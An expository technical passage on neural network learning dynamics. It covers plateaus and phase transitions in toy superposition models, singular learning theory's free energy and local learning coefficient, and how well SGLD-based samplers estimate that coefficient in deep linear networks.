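In every step but the last, the network represents one more feature and has one fewer constant guess, while the number of silent features stays the same. This happens because of the ReLU. A feature with a constant guess has an active output, so training can still give it a vector. But a silent feature's output does not respond to small changes in the weights, so gradient descent gets no signal to revive it. In these sequences, the number of silent features at the first plateau therefore largely determines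 how low the loss gets. The first sequence stops at a loss of 0.167, more than three times that of the hexagon.

The step from 5 to 5⁺ is the exception because it turns a silent feature into a constant guess. Chen and colleagues plotted individual runs that include every step in the table except this one. They also estimated the complexity of the solution during training, and the estimate rose with each step.

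### Plateaus that are not saddles

A deep linear network without weight decay has no poor local minima, but the toy model does. Chen and colleagues calculated the curvature of the loss at 5⁺ and found it positive in every direction except one, which corresponds to rotating all the feature vectors together and leaves the loss unchanged. The 5⁺ is therefore a local minimum. The plain pentagon is also a local minimum, with additional flat directions because the model always outputs zero for the sixth feature.

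A hexagon would lower the loss from 0.062 to 0.048, but no downhill path leads to it from near 5⁺. This helps explain why no run went from a pentagon to a hexagon. Chen and colleagues say this might still happen, with a low probability at each step, because the randomness of small batches can push the weights uphill. Moving from 5 to 5⁺ also requires such a push, unless the run passes the pentagon without settling into it. Local minima may also be why Elhage and colleagues had to fit their two-dimensional models several times.

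### Do the starting points create the plateaus?

Chen and colleagues chose the noisy 4-gon so that runs would soon pass near critical points with a high loss, which makes transitions easier to observe. The first plateau of each run is therefore partly a result of this choice. Even so, transitions were uncommon. The paper used 30 random seeds and shows every run that had a transition, about eight in all.

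The 400 runs from posterior samples had more varied starting points, but some of them probably began close to a catalogued critical point. This is because squares with silent corners still make up a noticeable share of the posterior, even though it is spread out with so few samples.

Neither set used the small random weights that most training starts from, so the experiments cannot show how often an ordinary run of this model has plateaus. They are better evidence of the losses at which plateaus occur when there are any. The 15 losses for squares come in five tight groups of three, with gaps of about 0.04 between the groups. The plateaus in the 400 runs lay mostly at catalogued values, whereas many would have fallen in these gaps if plateaus could occur at any loss. Chen and colleagues also inspected the weights in the individual runs, and the shapes matched the catalogue.

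### A larger model with a smooth curve

With many more features, the loss can fall smoothly for most of training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, a different group from the one that catalogued the polygons, studied a network with 1,024 features. Feature i is active with a probability proportional to i^(−a), and on average one feature is active per input. A fixed "teacher" multiplies each feature by i^(−b), so that later features count for less, and a "student" network learns to reproduce the result. The student computes

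y = ReLU(WᵀBWx + bias),

where W is a random matrix that compresses the features into K dimensions. Training changes the K × K matrix B and the bias but leaves W alone, so the directions of the features never move.

For comparison, the group trained a student without superposition. It has as many dimensions as features, W is the identity matrix, and there is no bias or ReLU. In this case they could derive the loss curve. The student has a single trainable matrix, so its coefficient for each feature approaches the target exponentially, at a rate proportional to the feature's frequency i^(−a). By time t it has learned the features up to an index of roughly t^(1/a). Each remaining feature adds a loss proportional to i^(−a−2b), and summing these gives

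L ∝ t^(−α), with α = (a + 2b − 1)/a.

The derivation applies in the middle of training, when the student has learned many features but still has many left to learn. It also requires a + 2b to be greater than 1. Simulations matched the predicted curves and exponents.

The group measured the exponent for students with superposition by fitting a power law plus a constant to the middle part of each loss curve, for K of 128, 256 and 512 and a range of values of a and b. The exponent was close to 1 every time. For a = 1.1 and b = 0, the formula without superposition gives only 0.09. Training ten times as long removes about 19% of the loss with an exponent of 0.09, and 90% of the loss above the fitted constant with an exponent of 1.

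This large difference depends on b. The formula is equivalent to α = 1 + (2b − 1)/a, which equals 1 when b = 0.5, the highest value the group tested. At that value, superposition no longer improves the exponent. The advantage is also temporary, because a student with fewer dimensions than features eventually reaches a loss it cannot get below, while the uncompressed student's loss keeps falling towards zero.

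Nobody has derived the exponent of 1. Chen and colleagues analysed two simplified linear versions of the compressed student, which suggest why features might learn at similar rates but do not produce this exponent. The exponent appears only with the ReLU and the bias, and the student without superposition has neither. The two students therefore differ in their output layer as well as in compression, so we cannot attribute the faster learning to overlapping directions alone.

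### Why no staircase appears

The uncompressed student learns its features in order of frequency, but its loss has no steps either. With a single trainable matrix, the coefficients rise without an initial plateau, and their rises overlap heavily. A coefficient takes about 22 times as long to reach 90% of its target as to reach 10%. For a = 1.1, feature 825 is therefore already 10% learned when feature 50 reaches 90%. Hundreds of features are partly learned at any moment, so the loss, which sums their contributions, falls smoothly.

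Compression also removes the order in which the student learns features. The random matrix W mixes common and rare features in each of the K dimensions, so each entry of B receives a signal from many features at once. When Chen and colleagues plotted the loss of each feature separately, the curves for the compressed student stayed close together and fell at the same time. At a point in training when the uncompressed student had learned about 400 of its features, the compressed student was learning all 1,024 in parallel.

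These curves do not show whether Elhage and colleagues were right to suspect that many small jumps underlie a smooth loss curve. The jumps they saw were changes in how features share dimensions, which cannot happen in a network with a fixed W, however many features it has. Chen and colleagues leave open whether learned or structured embeddings could outperform random ones. Testing the suspicion would require training W in a network of this size and tracking each feature's dimensionality along with the loss.

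## Bayesian transitions and the trade between fit and complexity

In the toy model with six features and two dimensions, Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent turn a pentagon into a hexagon. The Bayesian posterior does switch from the pentagon to the hexagon as the number of samples grows, because a region's posterior probability depends both on how well its weights fit the data and on how many of them fit well. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, predicts the sample size at which such switches happen.

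### Fit, volume and free energy

Up to a constant factor, the posterior probability of a region is the sum of exp(−nLₙ(w))φ(w) over all the weights in it, where Lₙ is the average loss on the n examples and φ is the prior. The free energy of the region is minus the logarithm of this sum and so combines fit and volume in one number,

Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

where the integral runs over the region and the logarithm is the natural one. The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. If two regions differ by 1 in free energy, one is about 2.7 times as probable as the other. If they differ by 5, the ratio is about 150.

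To separate fit from volume, let w* be the point with the lowest loss in a region, and let V(ε) be the prior probability of the weights in that region whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

If the loss depends on a single weight as w², it stays below ε when |w| < √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(1/2) and λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the volume is proportional to ε^(1/4) and λ is ¼. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first volume 100-fold but the second only 10-fold. A flatter minimum therefore has a lower λ and keeps more of its volume as ε shrinks.

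With several weights, each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to λ, and each direction in which the loss stays constant adds nothing, so a bowl-shaped minimum with d weights has λ = d/2. Neural networks usually have a smaller λ because many changes to their weights don't change the output. In the two-weight network with loss ½(s − ab)², the best weights form the curve ab = s. The loss is zero along this curve, so λ is ½ even though there are two weights.

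If s = 0, the best weights are the two axes, which cross at the origin. The coefficient is still ½, but the crossing adds volume, so V(ε) is proportional to √ε log(1/ε). A second number, the multiplicity m, accounts for the logarithmic factor. It is 1 when there is no such factor and 2 here.

### Watanabe's formula

For weights whose loss is above the minimum by much less than 1/n, the factor exp(−n × excess) is close to 1, and for weights whose excess is much larger than 1/n it is close to zero. The integral in the free energy is therefore roughly exp(−nL(w*)) multiplied by V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives the two leading terms of Watanabe's formula:

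Fₙ = nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded.

The first term penalises poor fit and the second penalises complexity, which here means how precisely the data must determine the weights. Statisticians have long used the special case λ = d/2, known as the Bayesian information criterion, to compare separate models. Chen and colleagues compare different regions of a single model in the same way and call this internal model selection.

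When a simple region competes with a complex one that fits better, the simple one can lead at first, but n grows faster than log n, so the better fit wins in the end. If Δλ is the increase in the coefficient and ΔL the decrease in loss, and the remaining terms are equal, the regions swap ranks when

n / log n = Δλ / ΔL.

If the better-fitting region is also the simpler one, the leading terms favour it at every sample size and there is no switch.

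The formula becomes exact only as n goes to infinity, but a switch happens at some finite n. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell from theory alone whether the approximation is good enough at that n, so they tested it by sampling.

### Counting what each polygon fixes

The model has 18 parameters, 12 in W and 6 biases. At the hexagon, rotating all six vectors together leaves the loss unchanged, and moving in any of the other 17 directions raises it. The coefficient is therefore half of 17, or 8.5.

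The pentagon leaves out the sixth feature. That feature's output stays at zero as long as its bias is sufficiently negative and its vector is short, so the bias and the vector's two coordinates are free within those limits. The rotation is also free, which leaves 14 constrained directions and a coefficient of 7. In the variant 5⁺, the model outputs a constant 1/12 for the sixth feature. This fixes the bias and forces the vector to be zero, so the coefficient is 8.5 again.

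| Arrangement | Constrained directions | Coefficient λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 14 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺ | 17 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 17 | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

An arrangement's loss and coefficient together determine whether it can be the most probable. The 5⁺ is as complex as the hexagon and fits worse, so at large n it should never be the most probable. The pentagon fits worst of the three, but it is simpler than the other two and so can be the most probable over some range of n.

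Counting directions in this way works only where the equally good weights form a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically away from it. The squares do not meet this condition, because their ReLUs are exactly at the point of switching on. Chen and colleagues therefore used numerical estimates of the coefficient for the squares.

### The test by sampling

They measured the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves randomly through weight space and, if it runs well, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Every weight had a standard normal prior. At each sample size they generated ten data sets, and for each they ran six chains from random starting points and kept 3,000 weight settings in total.

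They sorted these settings by the number of corners in the outline of the six vectors and the number of positive biases. For example, they assigned a setting with five corners and no positive bias to the pentagon's region. These counts can misclassify weights that only happen to have five corners. To check the sorting, they projected the samples onto a plane where similar arrangements cluster, and inspected examples from each cluster. At sample sizes above 400, the samples lay close to the catalogued polygons.

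The pentagon was the most common arrangement at n = 500 and the hexagon at n = 700. The switch happened between n = 600 and n = 700. The theoretical curves, which are based on the formula, crossed at about n = 600. At n = 1,000, most samples were hexagons, followed by pentagons and a few 5⁺ arrangements.

Smaller models also behaved as expected. With four features, the square dominated the posterior at every sample size. It reconstructs the data perfectly, and no triangle does. With five features, the posterior switched from the square to the pentagon as the sample size grew. The 4⁺ never dominated, although its loss of 0.057 is lower than the square's 0.067. It is more complex than the square, and by the time there are enough samples for its better fit to outweigh its added complexity, the pentagon, with a loss of 0.016, has a higher posterior probability than either.

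The method works only in a limited range of sample sizes. Below about 400, the posterior is so spread out that many samples don't resemble any catalogued arrangement, and Chen and colleagues caution against reading much into the curves there. At n = 4,000, the chains got stuck. Most started near 5⁺ and rarely left, so the proportion of hexagons mostly depended on how many chains had started at one. Although the chains are meant to sample the whole posterior, they had the same trouble as gradient descent, which also fails to get from 5⁺ to the hexagon.

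### Where the prediction of 600 comes from

The prediction solves the equation

−0.02055n + 1.5 log n + 2.7535 = 0.

The first number is the difference in loss between the hexagon and the pentagon, and the second is the difference in their coefficients. The third is an estimate of the difference in their constant terms, which Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to the prior. A standard normal prior makes large weights less probable, and the hexagon has longer vectors and more negative biases than the pentagon. The solution is n = 601, compared with 445 without the constant.

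The calculation contains an inconsistency, however. In Watanabe's formula, the loss has to be the negative log-probability of an example. The paper defines that probability as proportional to exp(−½‖x − x′‖²), where x′ is the reconstruction, so the loss in the formula is half the squared error. The values 0.06874 and 0.04819 are whole squared errors. Halving their difference changes the predicted switch considerably:

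| Difference in loss | Two leading terms only | With the constant for the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02055 (whole squared error) | 445 | 601 |
| 0.010275 (half, as in the stated likelihood) | 1,010 | 1,317 |

The constant for the prior does not remove the mismatch. It delays the predicted switch in both cases, so with the halved loss it moves the prediction further from the observed range. For the switch to occur at n = 650, the constants would have to favour the hexagon by about 3.0, but they are estimated to favour the pentagon by 2.75.

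The switch from 4⁺ to the pentagon has the same problem. Chen and colleagues calculate that it happens at n ≈ 380, using an estimated coefficient for the 4⁺. With the halved loss and the same constants, it would not happen until about n = 850, but the pentagon already dominated the samples at n = 500.

One plausible explanation is that the sampling program used the whole squared error, contrary to the description in the paper. In that case the prediction and the experiment refer to the same posterior. The other is that the constants are incomplete, which is certainly true to some extent. When the loss rises quadratically in some direction with curvature h, the exact contribution to the free energy is ½ log(nh/2π), but the formula keeps only ½ log n. In this model, the loss is an average over six features, and all the curvatures around the two polygons are below 1. The formula therefore overestimates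 the free energy from every constrained direction, and the hexagon has three more of these than the pentagon. A rough calculation that includes the curvatures, but ignores how much room the pentagon's unused feature has, lowers the halved-loss prediction from 1,317 to around 500.

The close match at 600 is weak evidence for the formula's accuracy, because reasonable choices of the constant terms shift the prediction by hundreds of samples in either direction. Chen and colleagues describe these terms as poorly understood. The qualitative result is much more secure. The hexagon has the lowest loss, so it must eventually dominate as n grows. The difference in volume, rather than loss, explains why the pentagon dominates at n = 500, and the leading terms alone predict the switch to within a factor of two.

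The switch is also more gradual than a jump. If we compare only the pentagon and the hexagon, and assume the calculation that gives 601 is accurate, the pentagon's share falls from 90% at about n = 480 to 10% at about n = 720.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

The same polygons dominate the posterior and explain the plateaus in training, which suggests that the two kinds of transition are related. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that whenever training moves from one critical point to another, there is also a sample size at which the posterior begins to put more weight on the second than on the first. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. They stress that the two transitions need not be related, and they do not claim that one causes the other.

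The easiest way to test the hypothesis is to check how the coefficient changes. A transition in training usually lowers the loss. If it also raises the coefficient, the leading terms guarantee that the two free energies cross at some n, provided the formula holds there. If it lowers the coefficient, the new arrangement fits better and is simpler, so the free energies should not cross unless the constants make them. A transition that lowers both the loss and the coefficient would therefore count against the hypothesis.

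In all the individual runs shown, the estimated coefficient jumped whenever the loss dropped, so the loss curve looks like a descending staircase and the coefficient curve like an ascending one. This held for every step in the four sequences of the previous section.

The transitions also met a second condition. When the posterior goes through several switches in a row, the later ones need more samples. The formula then implies that each switch must reduce the loss by less per unit of added complexity than the one before. The steps taken in training followed this pattern, so their order in time matched the predicted order in sample size.

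Two steps, 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ and 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻, remained inconclusive. In both, the network goes from representing one feature to representing two. The free energy curves cross, but at so few samples that the formula is unreliable and a small error in the coefficients or constants could remove the crossing.

### How much the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis works in one direction only, since a Bayesian transition such as the one from pentagon to hexagon need not have a counterpart in training. The training runs used 1,000 samples, a number at which the posterior is mostly on the hexagon, but the four recorded sequences all ended at squares or pentagons. Gradient descent on this model therefore doesn't behave like sampling weights from the posterior, and one cannot predict where a run will stop from the free energies at n = 1,000.

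A transition is global if the most probable region changes, and local if two regions swap ranks, whether or not either is the most probable. The hypothesis requires only a local transition. By the paper's figures for the loss and the coefficient, 5⁺ overtakes the pentagon at about n = 1,590. At that point the hexagon is about a hundred million times as probable as either, so the swap makes no visible difference to the posterior.

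The test was also not very demanding. In the catalogue, arrangements with a lower loss mostly have a higher coefficient, since representing another feature pins down more weights. Almost any series of moves to lower loss would therefore have shown the loss stepping down and the coefficient stepping up. A move from 5⁺ to the hexagon, which no run made, would have been more revealing, because both have a coefficient of 8.5 and the leading terms favour the hexagon at every sample size. Only the prior would produce a crossing, at about n = 200, which is too few samples for the formula to be trustworthy.

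So far, the hypothesis only describes a regularity in one small model. It doesn't explain why gradient descent, which depends only on the local slope of the loss, should follow an order set by volumes, or predict how long a plateau will last.

### Why saddles do not fit the formula

The hypothesis has a more fundamental problem in deep linear networks. Watanabe's formula assumes that the central point of each region has the lowest loss in that region. The pentagon, the 5⁺ and the hexagon meet this condition because they are local minima, but a saddle cannot, because there are points with lower loss arbitrarily close to it.

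For example, the two-weight network with s = 1 has a saddle at a = b = 0, where the loss is 0.5. In a disc of radius 0.1 around the saddle, the lowest loss is about 0.495, on the edge. With n = 1,000 samples, the factor exp(−nL) is about 150 times larger there than at the centre, and with n = 10,000 it is more than 10^20 times larger. As n grows, the disc's share of the posterior comes increasingly from its edge, so the disc does not represent the saddle.

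The definition of the coefficient also fails. V(ε) is the prior probability of the weights whose loss is less than ε above the loss at the centre, including all weights with a lower loss. In the disc, the loss is lower than at the centre when a and b have the same sign, so as ε goes to zero, V(ε) approaches half of the disc's prior probability instead of zero, and there is no exponent λ to measure.

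Choosing larger regions does not help. For example, one region could contain all the weights for which a linear network has learned the strongest mode but not the second. The loss in this region falls as the second mode grows, so the best weights lie on the border with the next region. Chen and colleagues cite results showing that, under some conditions, every critical point of a deep linear network that is not a global minimum is a strict saddle, where the loss curves downwards in some direction. Under those conditions, the network's plateaus come from strict saddles, to which the formula does not apply.

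Training in deep linear networks still goes from simple to complex, because each mode the network learns raises the rank of its overall matrix. Chen and colleagues' description of learning as a path towards lower loss and higher complexity therefore fits both models. But rank is a different measure of complexity from λ, and a rising rank does not imply that the posterior switches at some sample size. Extending the hypothesis to linear networks would require another definition of a region's free energy, or different regions.

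### A coefficient that falls during training

One published measurement on the toy model appears to contradict the ascending staircase. In *Dead-Direction Signatures*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) looked for alternatives to estimating the local learning coefficient that need less computation. They tested whether several quantities computed from a network's activations and gradients change at the same moment as the estimated coefficient. One test case was a toy model with six features and two dimensions, trained in a single run of 20,000 steps. At the main transition, around step 250, the loss fell from 0.0013 to 0.00082 and the estimated coefficient also fell, from 0.243 to 0.075.

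The two experiments used networks of the same size but differed in almost everything else:

| | Chen and colleagues | Shirodkar and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per input | Exactly one | None in 99.4% of inputs |
| Importance of the features | Equal | Each 0.85 times that of the one before |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | Adam |
| First measurement | At a plateau | At step 0 |
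| Estimated coefficient | Rises as the loss drops | Falls as the loss drops |

The most important limitation of the comparison is that its "before" value comes from the initial weights, which are not near any known critical point. The hypothesis concerns moves between two critical points, and λ describes the volume around a point that is at least locally optimal. An estimator still returns a number at arbitrary weights, but this number has no clear relation to the complexity of a solution. A fall from step 0 to step 250 therefore provides little evidence about what would happen between two plateaus.

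The estimates are also suspiciously small. The theoretical values for the pentagon and the hexagon are 7 and 8.5, at least 28 times the larger of the two estimates. Unequal importance may lead the network to a different arrangement with a lower coefficient, but hardly one as low as 0.075, because storing even a single feature accurately constrains the length of its vector and its bias, and these two directions alone contribute 1 to the coefficient.

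Extreme sparsity could explain such low readings. Each feature is active in only one input in a thousand, so changing the weights barely affects the average loss. Multiplying the loss by a small constant doesn't change the true coefficient, because the volume still shrinks with the same exponent. But an estimator uses a finite sample size and fixed settings, so a nearly flat loss can give a reading close to zero at any weights. The fall from 0.243 to 0.075 may therefore reflect a change in the average steepness of the loss around the weights.

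Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, is a less likely cause. It can change the path training takes, but it cannot change the coefficient of a given point, which depends only on the loss and the prior.

Shirodkar and Narayanan present the result as a check that their measures detect the transition, and do not discuss the direction of the change. The result does not refute the hypothesis, but it shows that the estimate does not reliably rise at every transition in the toy model across all choices of data, settings and moments to compare. A direct test would be to train the model of Chen and colleagues with Adam, wait for the plateaus, and estimate the coefficient at each plateau over many runs.

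### What an S-shaped curve can show

Critics of this research have raised the more basic question of whether the sudden drops in the loss of larger networks are phase transitions in any strict sense. An S-shaped curve can arise because several parts of a network are useful only in combination, as in the two-weight network, where the best weights never change. These critics think induction heads, which are components of language models that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, probably form for the same kind of reason.

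Defenders reply that the two kinds of transition need separate evidence. The switch in the posterior is a first-order transition in the physicists' sense, if the posterior is treated as a physical system's probability distribution over its states. The drop during training is a transition in the sense used in dynamical systems theory, for which training needs only to move from the influence of one critical point to that of another. Critics agree that simple models with an S-shaped curve have dynamical transitions by that standard.

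The defenders also concede that the link between the two kinds of transition is not obvious. They argue that, with enough samples, the only real obstacle to a Bayesian counterpart is a coefficient that fails to rise. In a large network, nobody can list the critical points or sample the whole posterior, but researchers can estimate the coefficient before and after a drop in the loss. A rise would make a Bayesian transition more credible, even if nobody had observed one. This argument relies on the formula's assumption about minima, which saddles violate, and on accurate estimates of the coefficient. When Chen and colleagues' results were new, the defenders accepted that nobody had yet established a Bayesian transition outside toy models.

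## Deep linear networks as a check on measurements of complexity

The defenders' argument at the end of the previous section depends on measuring the local learning coefficient before and after a drop in the loss. In a network of ordinary size, researchers can only estimate the coefficient by sampling, and nobody knows its true value. The estimates can be wrong, as suggested by the implausibly low ones that Shirodkar and Narayanan got for a toy model. For deep linear networks, however, mathematicians have calculated the coefficient exactly, so anyone can check a sampler's estimates against the true values.

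### Exact values for a small network

Aoyagi (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, solved the case of two weight matrices. Hayashi (2020), in *The Exact Asymptotic Form of Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, built on this result to analyse a statistical model of topics in text, and the two-matrix formula can be read off from Hayashi's theorem. If the input, hidden and output layers all have width d, and the data come from a matrix of rank r plus noise, the coefficient is

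λ = (d + r)(3d − r)/8,

with an extra 1/8 when d + r is odd. In 2024 Aoyagi published a formula for any number of layers, and with two matrices of width 4 it gives the same values:

| Rank of the target | Constraints from the target's modes | Constraints from the remaining directions | Coefficient λ | Multiplicity m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 7.5 | 1 |
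| 3 | 15 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

The network has 32 weights, so a bowl-shaped minimum would have a coefficient of 16. The largest value in the table is half that. It occurs when the target has rank 4, where the data determine all 16 entries of the overall matrix W₂W₁, giving a coefficient of 8. The other 16 directions are free, because inserting any invertible 4 × 4 matrix followed by its inverse between W₂ and W₁ doesn't change the product.

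The middle columns come from a simpler way to calculate λ. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, used Aoyagi's formula to show that λ for a deep linear network is half the codimension of the set of optimal weights. The codimension is the number of independent constraints that weights must satisfy to belong to the largest part of this set.

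For a target of rank 0, the optimal weights are those with W₂W₁ = 0. Suppose W₁ has rank k. Forcing a 4 × 4 matrix down to rank k takes (4 − k)² constraints. W₂ must then send each of the k directions that W₁ can produce to zero, at a cost of 4 constraints per direction. The total is

(4 − k)² + 4k,

which equals 16, 13, 12, 13 and 16 as k goes from 0 to 4. The largest family of solutions is the one with the fewest constraints. It has k = 2, where each matrix blocks two of the four dimensions, and half of 12 is 6.

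The other rows work the same way. Representing r modes takes r(8 − r) constraints, and the remaining directions reduce to the rank-0 problem in a network of width 4 − r. For ranks 1 and 3, two families tie for the fewest constraints, so the multiplicity is 2. The coefficient rises with the rank of the target but is not a count of modes, since the first mode adds 1 to it and the fourth adds nothing.

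The smaller families have their own local coefficients. If W₁ is zero and W₂ is invertible, any change to W₁ raises the loss, so all 16 of its entries are constrained and the coefficient is 8. All the families meet where both matrices are zero. The largest family determines the volume nearby, so the coefficient there is 6. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can therefore differ in complexity.

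### More layers, lower complexity

Adding layers increases the number of weights but can lower the coefficient. With a rank-0 target and width 4, the layers between them have to block four dimensions. If layer i blocks aᵢ of them, the number of constraints is

½(16 + Σ aᵢ²),

which is smallest when the layers share the work as evenly as possible. The coefficient is 8 for one matrix, 6 for two, 5.5 for three and 5 for four. After that it stays at 5, because four dimensions cannot be split among more than four layers. Half the number of weights, meanwhile, rises from 8 for one matrix to 32 for four.

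*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) evaluated Aoyagi's formula for many random linear networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and found the same trend. A sampler whose estimates only tracked the number of weights would be very inaccurate on these networks.

### How sampling gives an estimate

The estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced measures how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights wander randomly around a trained point w*. It uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent on small batches with random noise added at every step. The procedure is as follows:

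1. Start at w* and set β = 1/log n, where n is the number of training examples.
2. Draw a small batch of examples, then record its loss L_m(w) and the gradient.
3. Update the weights by w ← w − (ε/2)[nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε η, where ε is the step size and η is a vector of standard normal random numbers.
4. Repeat the second and third steps thousands of times, and discard the early part of the run, during which the loss is still climbing.
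5. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply the difference by nβ.

The term with γ pulls the weights back towards w*, which keeps the sampler in one neighbourhood. If the sampler works correctly, it visits weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w)), apart from the effect of the pull. Since β, which physicists would call an inverse temperature, is below 1, this distribution is a flattened version of the posterior.

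The scaling in the last step follows from the definition of λ. The volume of weights whose excess loss is below E grows like E^λ, so the sampled excess loss has a probability density proportional to E^(λ−1)e^(−nβE). The mean of this distribution is λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. Watanabe proved that with β = 1/log n, the average estimate approaches the true λ as n grows, if the sampling is exact and confined to a bounded region around the point.

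The sampler has to detect very small differences in loss from noisy batches. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so a coefficient of 6 corresponds to an average excess loss of 0.000083, and a coefficient of 7.5 to 0.000104.

The pull also distorts the result. In a direction where the loss rises as ½hw², the estimator reads

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

instead of ½. The error is negligible for steep directions. With γ = 1 and a million examples, however, a direction with curvature 0.00001 counts for 0.21, and one with curvature 0.0000001 for almost nothing. This is how a nearly flat loss, like the one in Shirodkar and Narayanan's toy model, can produce a very low reading.

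The step size needs the most care. If it is too small, the sampler stays too close to w* and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the weights grow without limit. Lau and colleagues recommend a diagnostic from an older sampling algorithm, which calculates how often a proposed step would pass a test for numerical error. They aim for 90 to 95% of steps to pass. Their instructions for correcting a bad value are reversed, since too many failures call for smaller steps.

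An estimate can even be negative when w* is not close to a local minimum and the sampler finds lower losses nearby, as it would at a saddle.

### Networks with up to 100 million weights

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about a thousand weights to about 100 million. The largest networks had up to 40 hidden layers and widths of up to 3,000. In half the cases, chosen at random, they replaced a weight matrix with one of random lower rank. Each network then generated its own training data, so its weights were optimal by construction. The samplers ran for 10,000 to 50,000 steps, and only the last tenth of those steps counted.

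The estimates were close to Aoyagi's values in every size class. They stayed close when the researchers first trained a network by stochastic gradient descent and measured at the point it reached, as would be necessary in practice. There were about 100 runs for each of the four smaller classes, 93 for networks of around 10 million weights and 54 for the largest. Some runs failed because the weights diverged.

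This is strong evidence that small batches and a soft pull can recover a complicated geometric quantity in a very large network, but the test is less strict than it looks. Lau and colleagues based their tuning advice mainly on experience with deep linear networks, so the settings suited the networks in the test. They also compared each estimate with the smallest coefficient among all optimal weights, although the network's own weights might have had a higher one. In the width-4 example with a rank-0 target, the correct coefficient ranges from 6 to 8, depending on the point.

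In a companion paper, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) separately tested whether small batches make the estimates less accurate. They used a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units to compare SGLD with a slower algorithm that computes gradients on all the data and rejects inaccurate steps. The two gave nearly identical estimates for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This suggests that batch noise is not a serious source of error in that network, but both estimates could still be wrong, since nobody has calculated the true coefficient.

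Furman and Lau also tracked a deep linear network through saddle-to-saddle training, using a modified version of the estimator. Each time the loss dropped, the estimate rose. This is plausible given the exact values in the table, where a target of higher rank generally has a higher coefficient. But those values apply to networks that already fit their targets. During a plateau the network is near a saddle, where the coefficient is undefined. The rising estimate is best read as a sign that the rank has changed, which they point out one can see from the loss anyway in a linear network.

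### Five samplers and two kinds of optimal point

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) turned the comparison into a benchmark. They removed the ambiguity about which coefficient is correct by constructing optimal weights whose local coefficient they could calculate. Within each network, all layers had the same width.

Their "special" points are the most degenerate ones, where many families of solutions meet and the coefficient is as low as possible. In the width-4 example with a rank-0 target, the point where both matrices are zero is special. "Generic" points come from matrices whose ranks are drawn at random, and most are less degenerate. Hitchcock and Hoogland applied a random change of basis in every layer to avoid testing only tidy matrices. This does not affect the coefficient. Calculating the coefficient at a generic point requires solving a series of integer optimisation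 problems, so the networks used for generic points had at most about 10,000 weights, while those used for special points had up to 100 million.

They compared five samplers:

- SGLD, as described above.
- RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which gives each weight its own step size, smaller where recent gradients have been large.
- An Adam-like version, which also averages the gradients over recent steps.
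- SGHMC, which adds momentum and friction to the motion.
- SGNHT, which adjusts the friction as it runs.

At special points, every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but for plain SGLD, a considerable fraction of the runs diverged at those step sizes. The RMSProp and Adam-like samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. Their advantage was clear for networks of 1 million and 10 million weights, smaller at 100 million and doubtful at 100,000.

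Researchers tracking a network through training usually care more about whether the coefficient went up or down than about its exact value. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore also counted how often a sampler put two networks in the right order by coefficient. In the larger networks, the same two samplers did best over the widest range of step sizes. They began to order networks correctly at smaller steps than they needed for accurate values, so a badly calibrated estimate can still be useful for comparing networks.

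Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp to the Adam-like sampler because its failures are obvious. Above a certain step size, its estimates jump far above the theoretical maximum of half the number of weights. The Adam-like sampler gets worse gradually, with little sign of this in its loss curve, so a user who didn't already know the correct answer could easily miss the problem.

The samplers' accuracy also depended on the kind of point. In the small networks where they could test both kinds, SGLD was accurate at generic points but gave values that were too low at special ones. The RMSProp and Adam-like samplers gave values that were systematically too high at generic points, with at most a mild upward bias at special ones. SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the upward bias and cannot tell whether it persists in larger networks.

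Both kinds of bias would exaggerate the difference between a degenerate point and a less degenerate one, since either the low value is too low or the high value is too high. So if a network's estimate rises during training, the direction of the change is safer to interpret than its size. The benchmark also gave each sampler the step size that worked best on average, which the experimenters could identify only because they knew the right answers.

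### Carrying the method to other networks

Even in linear networks, no theorem explains why the samplers work. The usual proofs that SGLD converges require the gradient of the loss to grow at most linearly with the weights. In a linear network with N matrices, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with just two matrices the gradient can grow as the cube of the weights. When the weights are large enough, a step overshoots the minimum and lands further away than it started, which makes the next step larger still. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a proof that the full-gradient version of SGLD diverges under such conditions. In practice, most runs never reach weights that large because they start at a minimum and last a limited time.

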